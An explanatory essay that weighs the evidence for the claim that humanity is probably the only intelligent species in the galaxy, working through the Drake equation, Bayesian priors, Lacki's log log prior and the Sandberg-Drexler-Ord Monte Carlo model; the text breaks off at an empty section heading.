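# How well supported is the claim that humanity is probably the only intelligent species in the galaxy?

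## The claim, its source and the terms needed to judge it

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the vast number of places where intelligent life could have arisen and the lack of any sign of it beyond Earth. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. Scientists have offered many answers since, and one of the simplest is that there is no other intelligent life to find. Williams (2018) supported this answer in *New model predicts that we're probably the only advanced civilization*, a June report for the space news site Universe Today. Williams wrote that, as things stand, "humanity is most likely the only intelligent species in the Milky Way Galaxy", and that people could now say so "with greater confidence".

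Williams was reporting on *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. They took the Drake equation, a formula for the number of civilizations in the galaxy, and replaced the usual single guesses for its inputs with wide ranges. They first found that, before considering that nobody has seen any aliens, it is "not at all unlikely" that humanity is alone. They cautioned that this result "does not mean that we are alone" and is "a statement about our state of knowledge, rather than a new measurement". After taking into account that nobody has seen any aliens, they put the probability that humanity is alone at 53% to 99.6% for the galaxy and 39% to 85% for the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach Earth.

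Williams's sentence recognizably summarizes this work, but it differs from the paper in what is counted, the degree of confidence and the reasons for that confidence. The formula makes these differences easier to see.

### The Drake equation and what it counts

Frank Drake, a radio astronomer, spent several weeks in 1960 listening for artificial signals from other stars. The attempt drew attention, and in November 1961 about a dozen scientists met at the Green Bank Observatory in West Virginia to discuss whether such listening was worth the trouble. Drake needed an agenda. He wrote down the things one would have to know in order to predict how hard a detection would be, and noticed that their product was a number of civilizations:

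N = R∗ × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The definitions below, and the summary of what is known about each term, follow the SETI Institute's *The Drake Equation*. The institute is a Californian organization devoted to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI).

| Factor | Meaning | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| R∗ | Number of stars suitable for intelligent life that form in the galaxy each year | Astronomers had an estimate already in 1961 |
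| fp | Fraction of those stars that have planets | Close to 1, within a factor of two or three |
| ne | Number of planets in each such system with an environment suitable for life | About 1, within a factor of two or three |
| fl | Fraction of suitable planets on which life appears | Unknown |
| fi | Fraction of planets with life on which intelligence emerges | Unknown |
| fc | Fraction of civilizations whose technology produces detectable signs | Unknown |
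| L | Average number of years for which they go on producing such signs | Unknown; humanity has managed less than a century |

Drake likened the logic to estimating the number of students at a university. If 1,000 freshmen arrive every year and each stays for four years, the university has about 4,000 students at any time. Similarly, the first six factors multiplied together give the number of new transmitting civilizations per year, and L is the average time they keep transmitting. The scientists at Green Bank guessed that about one new civilization appears each year. Drake later combined that guess with an average L of 10,000 years and got 10,000 civilizations. If he had assumed an L of 200 years, he would have got 200. N is proportional to every factor, so if fl is a million times smaller than supposed, N is also a million times smaller, however well astronomers know the first three terms.

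N in the Drake equation is the number of *detectable* civilizations. In remarks quoted by Universe Today, Drake explained that the equation "was aimed at the radio search", so a species can be intelligent without adding to N. Homo sapiens is roughly 300,000 years old but has been sending out strong radio signals for less than a hundred years. An astronomer elsewhere searching for such signals, however well equipped, would have missed us for more than 99.9% of our history. To use invented numbers, suppose that one intelligent species in ten ever builds transmitters, that those species transmit for 1,000 years, and that an intelligent species survives for a million years on average. There would then be 10,000 intelligent species alive in the galaxy for every civilization in N. Williams's sentence is therefore about a larger group than the one the equation counts. The slip is harmless if life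 or intelligence almost never arises, because there would be few intelligent species whether or not they transmit. But if technology is rare or brief, N could be tiny in a galaxy with many intelligent species.

N is also an average, so it need not equal the number of civilizations that exist. If civilizations arise independently of one another, the probability that there are none besides ours is e to the power of minus the expected number of others. An expected number of 0.5 therefore gives about a 61% chance of none and a 39% chance of at least one. The chance of none is 37% for an expected number of 1, and still 5% for an expected number of 3. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord treat the cases where N is below one as the cases where humanity is alone, and note in a footnote that the two differ. This simplification makes little difference in their model, because a good part of the probability lies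 on values of N far below one. At an expected number of 0.001, for example, the chance of none is 99.9%. But readers who miss the footnote can easily mistake "N is less than one" for a statement about the actual count. The SETI Institute says an N of 1 means that Earth has the only transmitting society in the galaxy, which is not necessarily true if N is an average.

The average can mislead in a second way, which Sandberg pointed out to Williams by email. The mean number of civilizations might be a hundred, he wrote, "and yet the probability that we are alone in the galaxy is 30%". For example, somebody might think there is a 30% chance that the conditions for intelligence are so demanding that practically no planet meets them, and a 70% chance that they are mild enough for about 143 civilizations. The mean is then 100, although neither scenario has 100 civilizations and the first has none.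 Reporting only the mean leaves out the 30% chance that there are none, and much of *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* is an argument against doing so.

### The Fermi observation and Bayes' rule

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord get the range of 53% to 99.6% by using Bayes' rule to revise their initial probabilities in light of what they call the Fermi observation, the fact that no sign of another civilization has turned up. This observation holds regardless of what Fermi himself meant, which is uncertain. According to Quartz's *We may have answered the Fermi Paradox*, he was likely questioning whether travel between the stars is possible, and later accounts turned this into doubt about the existence of aliens.

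Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, when new evidence comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Examples, Tables, and Proof Sketches* gives an example. Joe belongs to a large population in which 3% of people use heroin. He tests positive on a drug test that correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of nonusers. How likely is it that Joe uses heroin?

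Take 10,000 people like Joe. Among them are 300 users, of whom 285 test positive. The other 9,700 do not use the drug, but the test wrongly flags a tenth of them, which makes 970. Of the 1,255 people with a positive result, 285 are users, or 22.7%. The credence before the evidence, 3%, is the *prior*, and the credence afterwards, 22.7%, is the *posterior*. The probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true is the *likelihood* of that hypothesis: 0.95 for "Joe is a user" and 0.10 for "Joe is not". Their ratio, 9.5, is the *Bayes factor*, which measures how strongly the evidence favors the first hypothesis over the second. In terms of odds the rule takes one line:

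posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Joe's odds of being a user start at 3 to 97. Multiplying them by the Bayes factor of 9.5 gives 28.5 to 97, which is again a probability of 22.7%. If Joe instead came from a group in which 30% of people use heroin, the same test, with the same Bayes factor, would give a posterior of 80%. The higher prior changes the conclusion from "probably not a user" to "probably a user", and the laboratory's report would not show that prior.

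Scientists try to design experiments so that everyone can agree on the likelihoods. Any remaining disagreement is then about priors, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains. There is no such agreement about alien civilizations. If humanity is alone, the probability of seeing nobody is practically 1. If there are others, that probability depends on how many there are, what they do and how well humans have looked, and no laboratory can measure it. The same empty sky can therefore be weak or strong evidence that we are alone. For someone who starts from even odds, if a galaxy with other civilizations would look empty to us nine times out of ten, the Bayes factor is 1.1 and the credence that we are alone rises from 50% to 53%. If such a galaxy would look empty only one time in a hundred, the factor is 100 and the credence rises to 99%.

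### From "should not surprise us" to "most likely"

The two ends of the range come from different assumptions about what the Fermi observation rules out, and the 99.6% figure depends on an argument about interstellar settlement. The two ends are therefore not the limits of a margin of error, and which number to prefer depends on which assumption one accepts. The calculation also does not support the claim in Futurism's *The Scientist Who Reevaluated The Drake Equation*, which includes an interview with Sandberg, that the other numbers in the range "are just as likely to be true" as the pessimistic ones.

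In odds, 53% is about 1.1 to 1 and 99.6% is 249 to 1. Moving from the lower figure to the upper one would take further evidence with a Bayes factor of about 220. Williams's "most likely" covers both, since both are above one half, but few people would use those words for a probability of 53%. The headline over his report made the stronger claim that humanity is probably the only advanced civilization in the observable universe. The authors' range for that region begins at 39%, and at that figure humanity is probably not alone there.

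The paper's first result gives even less support to "most likely", because calling an empty sky unsurprising means only that its probability is not small. A 30% chance of rain makes rain unsurprising, but a dry day is still more likely. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord set out to show that an empty sky poses no paradox, and a probability of 30% would have supported that nearly as well as 60%. Only their second result, which takes the Fermi observation into account, bears on whether humanity is *probably* alone.

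The "greater confidence" that we are alone can come from admitting uncertainty, without learning anything new about the galaxy. Settling on a single value for each of Drake's factors and arriving at 10,000 civilizations in effect rules out an empty galaxy. But if fl might be 0.1 or might be dozens of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) smaller, an empty galaxy becomes a serious possibility, and the probability that we are alone goes up. Sandberg told Universe Today in the same email that "we shouldn't be too surprised if we find intelligence!" He also told Futurism that even a tiny bit of information could change our knowledge a great deal, whereas greater confidence in a conclusion usually suggests that it has more evidence behind it and would take more to overturn.

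Williams deserves some defense. Just before the sentence in question, he wrote that the findings do not mean humanity is alone in the universe, and just after it, that much more needs to be learned. He also quoted Sandberg's explanations at length, including the statement that there is "a fairly high likelihood that we are alone". "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" itself ends more boldly than it begins. It answers the question of where the aliens are with "probably extremely far away", and quite possibly beyond the cosmological horizon, where no signal could ever reach us. Williams's phrase "most likely the only intelligent species" in the galaxy has a basis in that answer, the boldest sentence in the paper, but leaves out the conditions on which it depends.

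Other outlets left out more of the qualifications. Quartz ran the headline "We are alone in the universe". The Week's *Humans 'probably only intelligent life in the Universe'* led with odds of "up to 99.6%", then applied the 39% to 85% range to life outside the observable universe, for which the authors had made no calculations. Kelleher (2018), in *We May Be All Alone in the Known Universe*, wrote in Fortune that it was "quite likely" humans were alone in the observable universe, though he also quoted the authors' warning in full.

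### What Sandberg and Shostak made of it

Futurism asked Sandberg whether the coverage had been fair. He said the paper is about handling uncertainty over an unknown probability, which is "at least two steps removed from everyday, solid reality", and he was thankful that people had not misunderstood it worse. The first step is the unknown probability itself, which is how often a suitable planet produces a civilization. The second is how belief should be spread over the possible values of that frequency, which is what the paper calculates. In a headline, a percentage that measures belief looks the same as one that measures frequency. Sandberg said there is "a pretty decent chance we are alone, given what we know", even for somebody very optimistic about alien intelligence. He added that current knowledge "does not mean we are alone" and that people have to check to find out. Asked what he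 believed, he said he thinks there is life and intelligence out there, since the universe looks infinite, but the work had made him think it is likely far away.

The best-known reply came from Seth Shostak, senior astronomer at the SETI Institute. In a column for NBC News, which also appeared as Euronews' *New study casts doubt on rise of alien life in our galaxy* (2018), he conceded the authors' main premise that many of the steps to intelligent life have unknown and possibly very low probabilities, but he objected to drawing conclusions from it before anyone has properly looked. He told McDonald, in *New Study Says We Could Be Alone in the Universe*, that he could step outside in Mountain View, California, and see no hippos on the streets, but it would be a mistake to infer that there are probably no hippos anywhere.

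Bayes' rule supports part of this objection. An absence of hippos in Mountain View is almost equally probable whether or not Africa is full of them, so the Bayes factor is close to 1 and Shostak learns almost nothing from the walk. If searches for aliens have been just as limited, their failure is equally weak evidence. But the objection applies only to the part of the argument that relies on failed searches, and the 53% hardly relies on them. It comes almost entirely from the prior, which is the authors' judgment of how rare life and intelligence might be, and would be nearly the same if no one had ever searched.

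In the column, Shostak wrote that by 1600 explorers had found no large polar continent in the waters they had crossed in the southern Atlantic and Pacific. Those two oceans cover 55 million square miles and Antarctica covers 5 million, so a careful thinker might have put the odds against a southern continent at more than ten to one. The thinker would have been wrong, and Shostak concludes that discoveries come from sending ships south and never from computing probabilities. This fails as an argument against probabilities, because odds of ten to one against still leave one chance in eleven, and events that likely are common. His example works better as a warning about reference classes, the groups of cases that a single case is taken to represent. Open ocean in temperate latitudes was a poor guide to the pole, and ships that stayed there could not have sighted a polar continent even if one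 existed.

Sandberg nearly agrees with Shostak's third point. If a probe found microbes on a moon of Jupiter or Saturn, Shostak wrote, it would "essentially guarantee" that biology is everywhere, and the Oxford analysis "could itself dissolve". Sandberg also told Futurism that such a search could reveal a lot, but he distinguished life that evolved independently from life that had spread from one planet to another. Only life that evolved independently would show that life starts easily. If the microbes shared ancestors with those on Earth, they would not be evidence of a second origin, and fl would remain about as uncertain as before. Even an independent origin would settle only fl. The step from microbes to intelligence, fi, would still be unknown, and Sandberg and his coauthors think it may be uncertain by as many orders of magnitude as the origin of life.

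## What a probability says when the evidence is thin

The claim that humanity is probably alone, based on what we know, can be true even if we know next to nothing. We can calculate a probability from a little information as readily as from a lot, and the number doesn't show how much we had. Readers of the phrase "based on what we know" may therefore wrongly suppose that scientists have learned a good deal about the question.

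### Probability and weight of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence. Probability depends on the balance between the evidence for and against the conclusion, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight.

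Keynes compared two urns, one holding black and white balls in equal numbers and the other holding them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both, but that figure has more weight for the first urn because we know what it contains. Keynes denied that more weight makes a conclusion more likely to be true, since each probability is correct given its own evidence. He was also unsure whether weight mattered much in practice.

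The amount of evidence behind a probability matters once more evidence comes in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the philosopher James Joyce argued that a single probability cannot easily represent the difference between the weight of evidence and its balance. Defenders of single probabilities point to what another philosopher, Brian Skyrms, called resiliency. A resilient credence changes little in response to new evidence.

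Take two coins, each with a 50% chance of heads as far as anyone can tell. One is untested. Somebody has tossed the other 1,000 times and counted 500 heads. Now each coin lands heads ten times in a row. To work out how far the estimates should move, suppose that before any tosses every bias is equally probable, from a coin that never lands heads to one that always does. The probability of heads on the next toss is then

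(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

For the untested coin, this rises from 1/2 to 11/12, or 92%. For the tested coin, it rises from 501/1,002, also 1/2, to 511/1,012, or 50.5%.

The 92% depends on the assumption about biases. Someone might instead believe that 999 coins in 1,000 are fair and that the remaining one is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. That person would also start at 50% for an untested coin, but ten heads in a row would raise the figure only to 67%. How far evidence moves a credence of 50% depends on what its holder believes about the possible biases, which can't be inferred from the 50% alone.

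A bare statement that humanity is probably alone also leaves out how easily new evidence could change that probability. Sandberg told Futurism that a tiny bit of information could change our knowledge a great deal, which in effect describes a credence with little resilience.

### Why no prior is neutral

Ideally, a prior would add nothing of its own, so that any conclusion came from the evidence. The traditional candidate is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability if there is no reason to favor one over another. But the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Aron Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* gives the example of an urn of marbles whose colors are completely unknown. The probability of drawing a black marble is 1/2 if the possibilities are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are the eleven basic color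 words of English.

Frequencies raise the same problem. Let f be the fraction of stars that have a civilization, and assume the galaxy has 100 billion stars. If f is below 1 in 100 billion (10⁻¹¹), the expected number of civilizations is below one. Each of the following priors could seem to express ignorance about f.

| Prior | Range | Probability that f is below 10⁻¹¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on f | 0 to 1 | 1 in 100 billion |
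| Uniform on 1/f, the number of stars per civilization | 1 to 10¹² | 90% |
| Log-uniform on f | 10⁻¹² to 1 | 8% |
| Log-uniform on f | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 | 89% |

A uniform prior on f, the fraction of stars with a civilization, puts 90% of the probability on values above one in ten. This makes an empty galaxy almost impossible before any evidence is considered, even though the prior looks impartial. The same quantity can be expressed as the number of stars per civilization, and a uniform prior on that number makes an empty galaxy very probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from climate science, where a uniform prior on either how long ice stays in a cloud or how fast it falls implies a non-uniform prior on the other.

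A log-uniform prior, which gives each order of magnitude the same probability, avoids this difficulty because it treats f and 1/f alike. This makes it attractive when nobody knows a quantity's order of magnitude. But it cannot extend all the way to zero, because that would take infinitely many orders of magnitude, so someone has to choose a lower bound. If the bound is 10⁻¹², only one of the twelve orders of magnitude lies below 10⁻¹¹, which gives the 8%. If it is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, 89 of the 100 do, which gives 89%. A bound of 10⁻²⁰ gives 45% and a bound of 10⁻²⁵ gives 56%, so whether the word "probably" is justified can depend on a choice between two bounds that no observation can distinguish. Researchers do use very wide ranges. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, for example, allows for 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the origin of life alone.

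Norton, a philosopher of science, calls this kind of mistake the inductive disjunctive fallacy in *Cosmic Confusions* (2010). In the prior that stops at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, each order of magnitude has a probability of 1%, which is meant to express no preference among them. The 89 orders of magnitude below 10⁻¹¹ add up to 89%, which looks like strong support for an empty galaxy, although no evidence supports it. Norton blames the use of probabilities to represent neutrality, because they do not distinguish a lack of support for a hypothesis from support for its opposite. A Bayesian can reply that a prior need not be neutral, since chemistry and biology may give reasons to favor some orders of magnitude over others. That is a fair reply, but the conclusion then depends on those reasons, so readers need to see them.

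The choice of prior can also change what a search appears to show, even when each prior is meant to assume as little as possible. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, considers an error-free survey that looks for a sign of life on a number of planets and finds nothing. With a uniform prior on the fraction of planets that have the sign, the survey would need to examine about 9 planets to provide strong evidence that the sign is absent, which Kipping defines as a Bayes factor above 10. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, which puts more probability near 0 and 1, it would need 32. The Habitable Worlds Observatory, a proposed space telescope, has a nominal sample of 25 planets. If it found nothing on any of them, Kipping's formulas would give a Bayes factor of 26 with the uniform prior and about 9, just short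 of strong evidence, with the Jeffreys prior.

### Tegmark's argument and Lacki's reply

In his 2014 book *Our Mathematical Universe*, the physicist Max Tegmark used a log-uniform prior to argue that we are probably alone in the observable universe. We do not know even the order of magnitude of the distance to the nearest civilization, so he gave each order of magnitude the same probability. The edge of the observable universe is about 46 billion light-years away, but the nearest civilization could be vastly farther away. Tegmark also ruled out the shorter distances because he thought we would have noticed a civilization that close. This leaves only a narrow range of distances at which a civilization could be inside the observable universe and still have escaped notice.

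Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, restates the argument in terms of the probability that a given planet produces intelligent life. The two versions are nearly equivalent. A sphere ten times as wide holds about a thousand times as many planets, so each order of magnitude in distance corresponds to three in probability. The observable universe has roughly 10²¹ rocky planets, so we should expect other intelligent life there if the probability per planet is above about 10⁻²¹. Suppose the prior is spread evenly over the 100 orders of magnitude from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The top 21 are above that threshold, so the probability that others exist is 21%. If the absence of visible aliens rules out the top ten, 11 of the remaining 90 are above it, and the probability falls to 12%.

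Lacki objects that Tegmark's argument leaves the lower bound on the probability per planet undefined, and that an extremely low bound makes it impossible to learn from evidence. Physics gives a rough bound. The observable universe has a finite number of possible configurations, so the probability per planet could be as low as about 10 to the power of −10¹²². With a log-uniform prior this wide, the probability that another intelligent species exists in the observable universe is only about 10⁻¹²². No detection could persuade anyone who held this prior, because fraud or hallucination would always be a more probable explanation.

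Lacki demonstrates the problem with an imaginary survey of ten billion planets that reports one civilization. The log-uniform prior in this example has a lower bound of 10 to the power of −10¹⁰⁰. Even if there were only one chance in ten billion that a glitch had produced the report, someone with this prior would put the probability that civilizations are anywhere near as common as the report suggests at about 10⁻⁹⁰. That person's belief in an empty universe would be extraordinarily resilient with no evidence behind it, so resilience is a sign of weight only if the prior allows a person to learn from evidence.

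Lacki's alternative starts from the number of conditions that a planet must meet before intelligence can arise. If each condition is independent of the others and holds half the time, the probability per planet is 1 in 1,024 with ten conditions and about 10⁻³⁰ with 100. So people who disagree about whether intelligence needs a few conditions or thousands will disagree enormously about how common it is. Lacki treats the order of magnitude of the number of conditions as the real unknown and spreads belief evenly over it, so the range from 10 to 100 conditions gets the same probability as the range from 100 to 1,000. This makes the prior even over the logarithm of the logarithm of the probability per planet, which is why Lacki calls it the log log prior.

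The result depends much less on the lower bound with this prior. Lacki gets an 18% probability that others exist in the observable universe when he sets the bound using the number of possible genome sequences, and 1.4% when he uses the number of possible configurations of the universe. The exponents of these two bounds differ by a factor of about 10¹¹³, and with a log-uniform prior the answers would differ by about the same factor. Other assumptions, including more opportunities for intelligence on each planet, raise the probability to as much as 47%. For a galaxy with 100 billion suitable sites, Lacki's approximation gives about 15% with the genome bound.

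Someone with the log log prior can also learn from the imaginary survey. If it had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a glitch, its report would make them about 95% confident that civilizations are about as common as it suggests. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, they would be only about 15% confident, which still seems too low for such a careful survey.

Lacki's log log prior reduces the effect of the arbitrary choice of where the range stops, but does not remove it. With the two ranges in the table, the prior gives values of f below 10⁻¹¹ a probability of about 2.5% if it stops at 10⁻¹² and 40% if it stops at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The motivation for the prior is also open to question, because intelligence might arise in many different ways. If so, a long list of the conditions that humans needed would be weak evidence of how rare intelligence is. Lacki concludes only that the prior favors our being isolated, and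 that we should not be confident that we are.

### A range of credences and the case for one number

If no single prior is clearly the right starting point, one option is to use several. The result is a set of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. For the coin tossed 1,000 times, the set would contain only values close to 50%, while for the untested coin it might run from 0% to 100%. For the galaxy, someone could use every log-uniform prior with a lower bound between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and report a credence of 8% to 89% that f is below 1 in 100 billion. *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) recommends imprecise credences as an answer to Norton, because they let a Bayesian represent ignorance without claiming that some prior is neutral.

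The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. An onlooker would find it hard to defend any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and the same goes for any exact figure for the fraction of planets on which intelligence arises.

The two ends of the 53% to 99.6% range in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" come from different assumptions about what the Fermi observation rules out. The range is therefore not an imprecise credence, and it does not show how much the answer would change with other priors. A wide range also does not always mean that evidence is lacking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave us with a wide range even though we have plenty of evidence.

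The main objection to imprecise credences is that a wide enough range may never narrow, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose the range for an untested coin runs from 0% to 100% because it includes every possible prior, and 1,000 tosses then give 500 heads. Most of the priors move close to 50%, but Vallinder shows that for any value between 0% and 100%, some prior ends up there. The range is therefore as wide as before, even though the evidence would convince almost anyone that the coin is close to fair. Joyce accepts this result for cases of extreme ignorance, arguing that people who know nothing about a coin also don't know how its tosses should change their opinions.

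Vallinder proves that leaving out the priors that start near 0% or 100% is not enough to narrow the range. If the range starts at 10% to 90%, one prior within it is equivalent to having already seen 6,000 tosses with 5,100 heads. That prior starts at 85%, and 500 heads in 1,000 new tosses lower it only to 80%. Priors equivalent to even more earlier tosses would move less, so the final range still runs from 10% to 90%. The range does narrow, to between 46% and 54%, if the set excludes any prior equivalent to more than 100 earlier tosses. But somebody has to choose that limit, much as somebody had to choose the lower bound on f.

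Vallinder concludes that people can avoid inertia only by accepting that the choice of priors is largely subjective, which gives up much of the advantage of a range over a single number. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise credences. For the galaxy, the danger comes from including a prior as extreme as the one in Lacki's demonstration. The range would then extend almost to certainty that we are alone, even after a credible report of another civilization.

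The case for a single number is that a range does not always settle a decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search costs $10 million and is certain to find another civilization in the galaxy if there is one. If the discovery would be worth $200 million to a funder, the search is worth paying for at any probability above 5% that others exist. A range of 8% to 89% for being alone leaves 11% to 92% for others, so the search is worth paying for under every prior in the set, and the funder does not have to choose among them. But if the discovery would be worth only $20 million, the threshold is 50%, so the search is worth paying for under some priors and not others, and the funder still has to decide whether to pay.

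Elga argues that imprecise credences can also permit plainly bad choices. Suppose somebody offers you two bets, one after the other, on the same toss of a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, while bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. With any single probability of heads, at least one bet has a positive expected value, because A does if the probability is below 60% and B does if it is above 40%. With a range of 0% to 100%, the expected value of each bet runs from a loss of $10 to a gain of $15, so it seems permissible to refuse A and then refuse B, giving up a certain $5.

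Elga later acknowledged that some rules for deciding with imprecise credences forbid refusing both bets, but those rules have odd consequences in other cases. Other philosophers accept that refusing both can be reasonable. Even if Elga were right about decisions, a single number might not be the best description of what somebody believes. The funder can use 40% to decide and still publish the full range, which would be more useful to another funder with a different threshold.

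## The Drake equation with uncertain inputs

A single prior on the fraction of stars with a civilization leaves out what astronomers and chemists know about particular steps toward one. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord instead gave each of the seven factors in the Drake equation its own range, narrow where there are measurements and very wide where there are none. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each factor and multiplies the seven to get N. The share of runs in which N is below 1 is the model's probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

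### A toy galaxy with nine factors

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the idea with an invented galaxy of 100 billion stars, where a star must meet nine conditions to have a civilization. If the chance of meeting each condition is exactly 0.1, one star in a billion meets them all, so the expected number of civilizations is 100. The probability that no star meets them all is (1 − 10⁻⁹) to the power of 100 billion, or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so finding that galaxy empty would be a real paradox.

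Now suppose nobody knows the nine chances, and each is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.2. Each still averages 0.1 and the expected number of civilizations is still 100, but the probability of an empty galaxy is now 21.45%.

Each factor can at most double from its average but can shrink to a tenth or a hundredth of it. If three of the nine are 0.02 and the rest are 0.1, the expected number falls from 100 to 0.8, whereas raising three to their maximum of 0.2 increases it only to 800. Most runs therefore fall well below the mean. The median is about 9 civilizations, while a minority of runs with hundreds or thousands keep the mean at 100.

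How much this matters depends on the width of the ranges. If each chance lay between 0.05 and 0.15, the average would again be 0.1, but the probability of an empty galaxy would be well under 1 in 1,000. Estimating the real probability of an empty galaxy therefore requires deciding how uncertain the real factors are.

### The ranges in the model

For six of the seven factors, the authors used log-uniform distributions. They treated the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears, fl, differently.

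| Factor | Range | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| R∗, suitable stars formed per year | 1 to 100 | 2 |
| fp, fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| ne, suitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| fl, fraction of suitable planets with life | 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x has a median of 1 | x has a standard deviation of 50 |
| fi, fraction of those with intelligence | 0.001 to 1 | 3 |
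| fc, fraction of those that are detectable | 0.01 to 1 | 2 |
| L, years for which they are detectable | 100 to 10 billion | 8 |

Astronomers can check the first three rows. Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, estimated that the galaxy has formed about 10 stars a year over its lifetime, that a tenth of them have a suitable mass, and that about 13% of those have a planet that could stay habitable. This gives roughly 0.1 habitable planets a year, which Prantzos considers optimistic. The ranges in the table multiply to between 0.01 and 100 a year. They include Prantzos's estimate, but their midpoint of 1 is about ten times higher. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, notes that ne has turned out to be at the optimistic end of earlier estimates.

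Nobody can check the other four rows in this way. The range for fi is far narrower than the hundred or so orders of magnitude Sandberg considers possible, and he has called it a simple illustration. The model's results before any search therefore depend mostly on the remaining unknown, the origin of life.

### Why the origin of life gets 50 orders of magnitude

In the formula for fl, x is the expected number of times that abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, happens on a suitable planet. It is the product of the rate of abiogenesis per unit of volume and time (λ), the volume of suitable material (V) and the time available (t). As with the number of civilizations, the chance of none is e⁻ˣ, so the chance that life starts at least once is 1 − e⁻ˣ. This chance is practically 100% when x is large and almost equal to x when x is very small, so an x of 10⁻²⁰ means that life starts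 on one suitable planet in 10²⁰.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" assumes that the logarithm of x, the number of origins of life per planet, follows a bell curve centered on x = 1, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This puts about two-thirds of the probability between 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁵⁰ origins per planet, and about 5% outside the range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

Most of the curve's width comes from λ. Life may have needed a whole ocean or only a pocket of brine in the ice, and it may have had ten million years or ten billion, but these uncertainties in V and t amount to some tens of orders of magnitude at most. λ is much more uncertain because the first living thing may have depended on many small molecules joining up in the right order, and the probability of that happening by chance falls exponentially with the length of the chain. RNA, a likely candidate, has four kinds of links,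 so there are about 10²⁴ possible chains of 40 links and 10¹²⁰ chains of 200. If only one chain of the required length can copy itself, a chemist who is unsure whether that length is 40 or 200 is unsure of the probability by 96 orders of magnitude.

Protein folding gives a second reason. A protein that moved through its possible shapes at random would take longer than the age of the universe to reach the right one. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected chains that do, but there was no such selection before life began. Water also tends to break up the long chains that life needs, so an ocean may be a worse place for life to start than its size suggests.

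Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, similarly argue for taking tiny values seriously. They write that if life required the chance assembly of one rather long RNA molecule, the probability per planet could easily be below 10⁻⁵⁰. A uniform prior would practically rule out probabilities that small.

These arguments are good reasons not to rule out a minute fl, but they do not show how probable it is. The RNA calculation was based on the assumptions that only one chain works and that it has to form by chance alone. If many chains can copy themselves, if mineral surfaces hold the links in place, or if life can start with something much shorter and improve in stages, the exponent could fall from 120 to nearly zero. Chemists do not know which of these is true. A standard deviation of 50 puts about 42% of the probability on values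 of x below 10⁻¹⁰, a figure that does not come from any experiment.

### The results before any search

The model gives a mean N of 27 million and a median of 0.32 before accounting for the failure to detect other civilizations. N is below 1 in 52% of runs. In 38% it is below 10⁻¹⁰, or less than one civilization for every ten billion galaxies, which the paper takes to mean that humanity is alone in the observable universe.

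Prantzos interprets an N below 1, such as 0.32, to mean that if the galaxy produces civilizations at a steady rate, the gap between one civilization and the next is usually longer than a civilization lasts.

The mean of N is nearly a hundred million times the median because a few runs produce enormous values. L, for example, has a median of a million years but a mean of about 540 million, because the values near the top of its range are so large. *Where is everybody?*, an article by the modeling software company Lumina, describes an independent reconstruction of the model in which N exceeded 100 million in only 1.9% of runs.

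Lumina's reconstruction gave a median N of 1.8 and a 48% probability that N is below 1, compared with the published 0.32 and 52%. Lumina could not find the reason even after reading the authors' code, but a difference in units would explain it. Lumina entered the standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, in which an order of magnitude is about 2.3 units, so its standard deviation was only about 22 orders of magnitude. Recalculating with 22 orders of magnitude gives 48%, and with 50 gives both published figures. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, also got 48% for the galaxy. Their 26% for the observable universe, against the published 38%, is close to what the narrower curve gives.

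The narrower curve makes little difference to the result for the galaxy but lowers the figure for the observable universe by about a third. Another reasonable prior changes that figure much more. The 2018 model gives a 62% probability of others in the observable universe, while Lacki's log log prior, which was meant to represent the same ignorance, gives 18%.

### What drives the 52%

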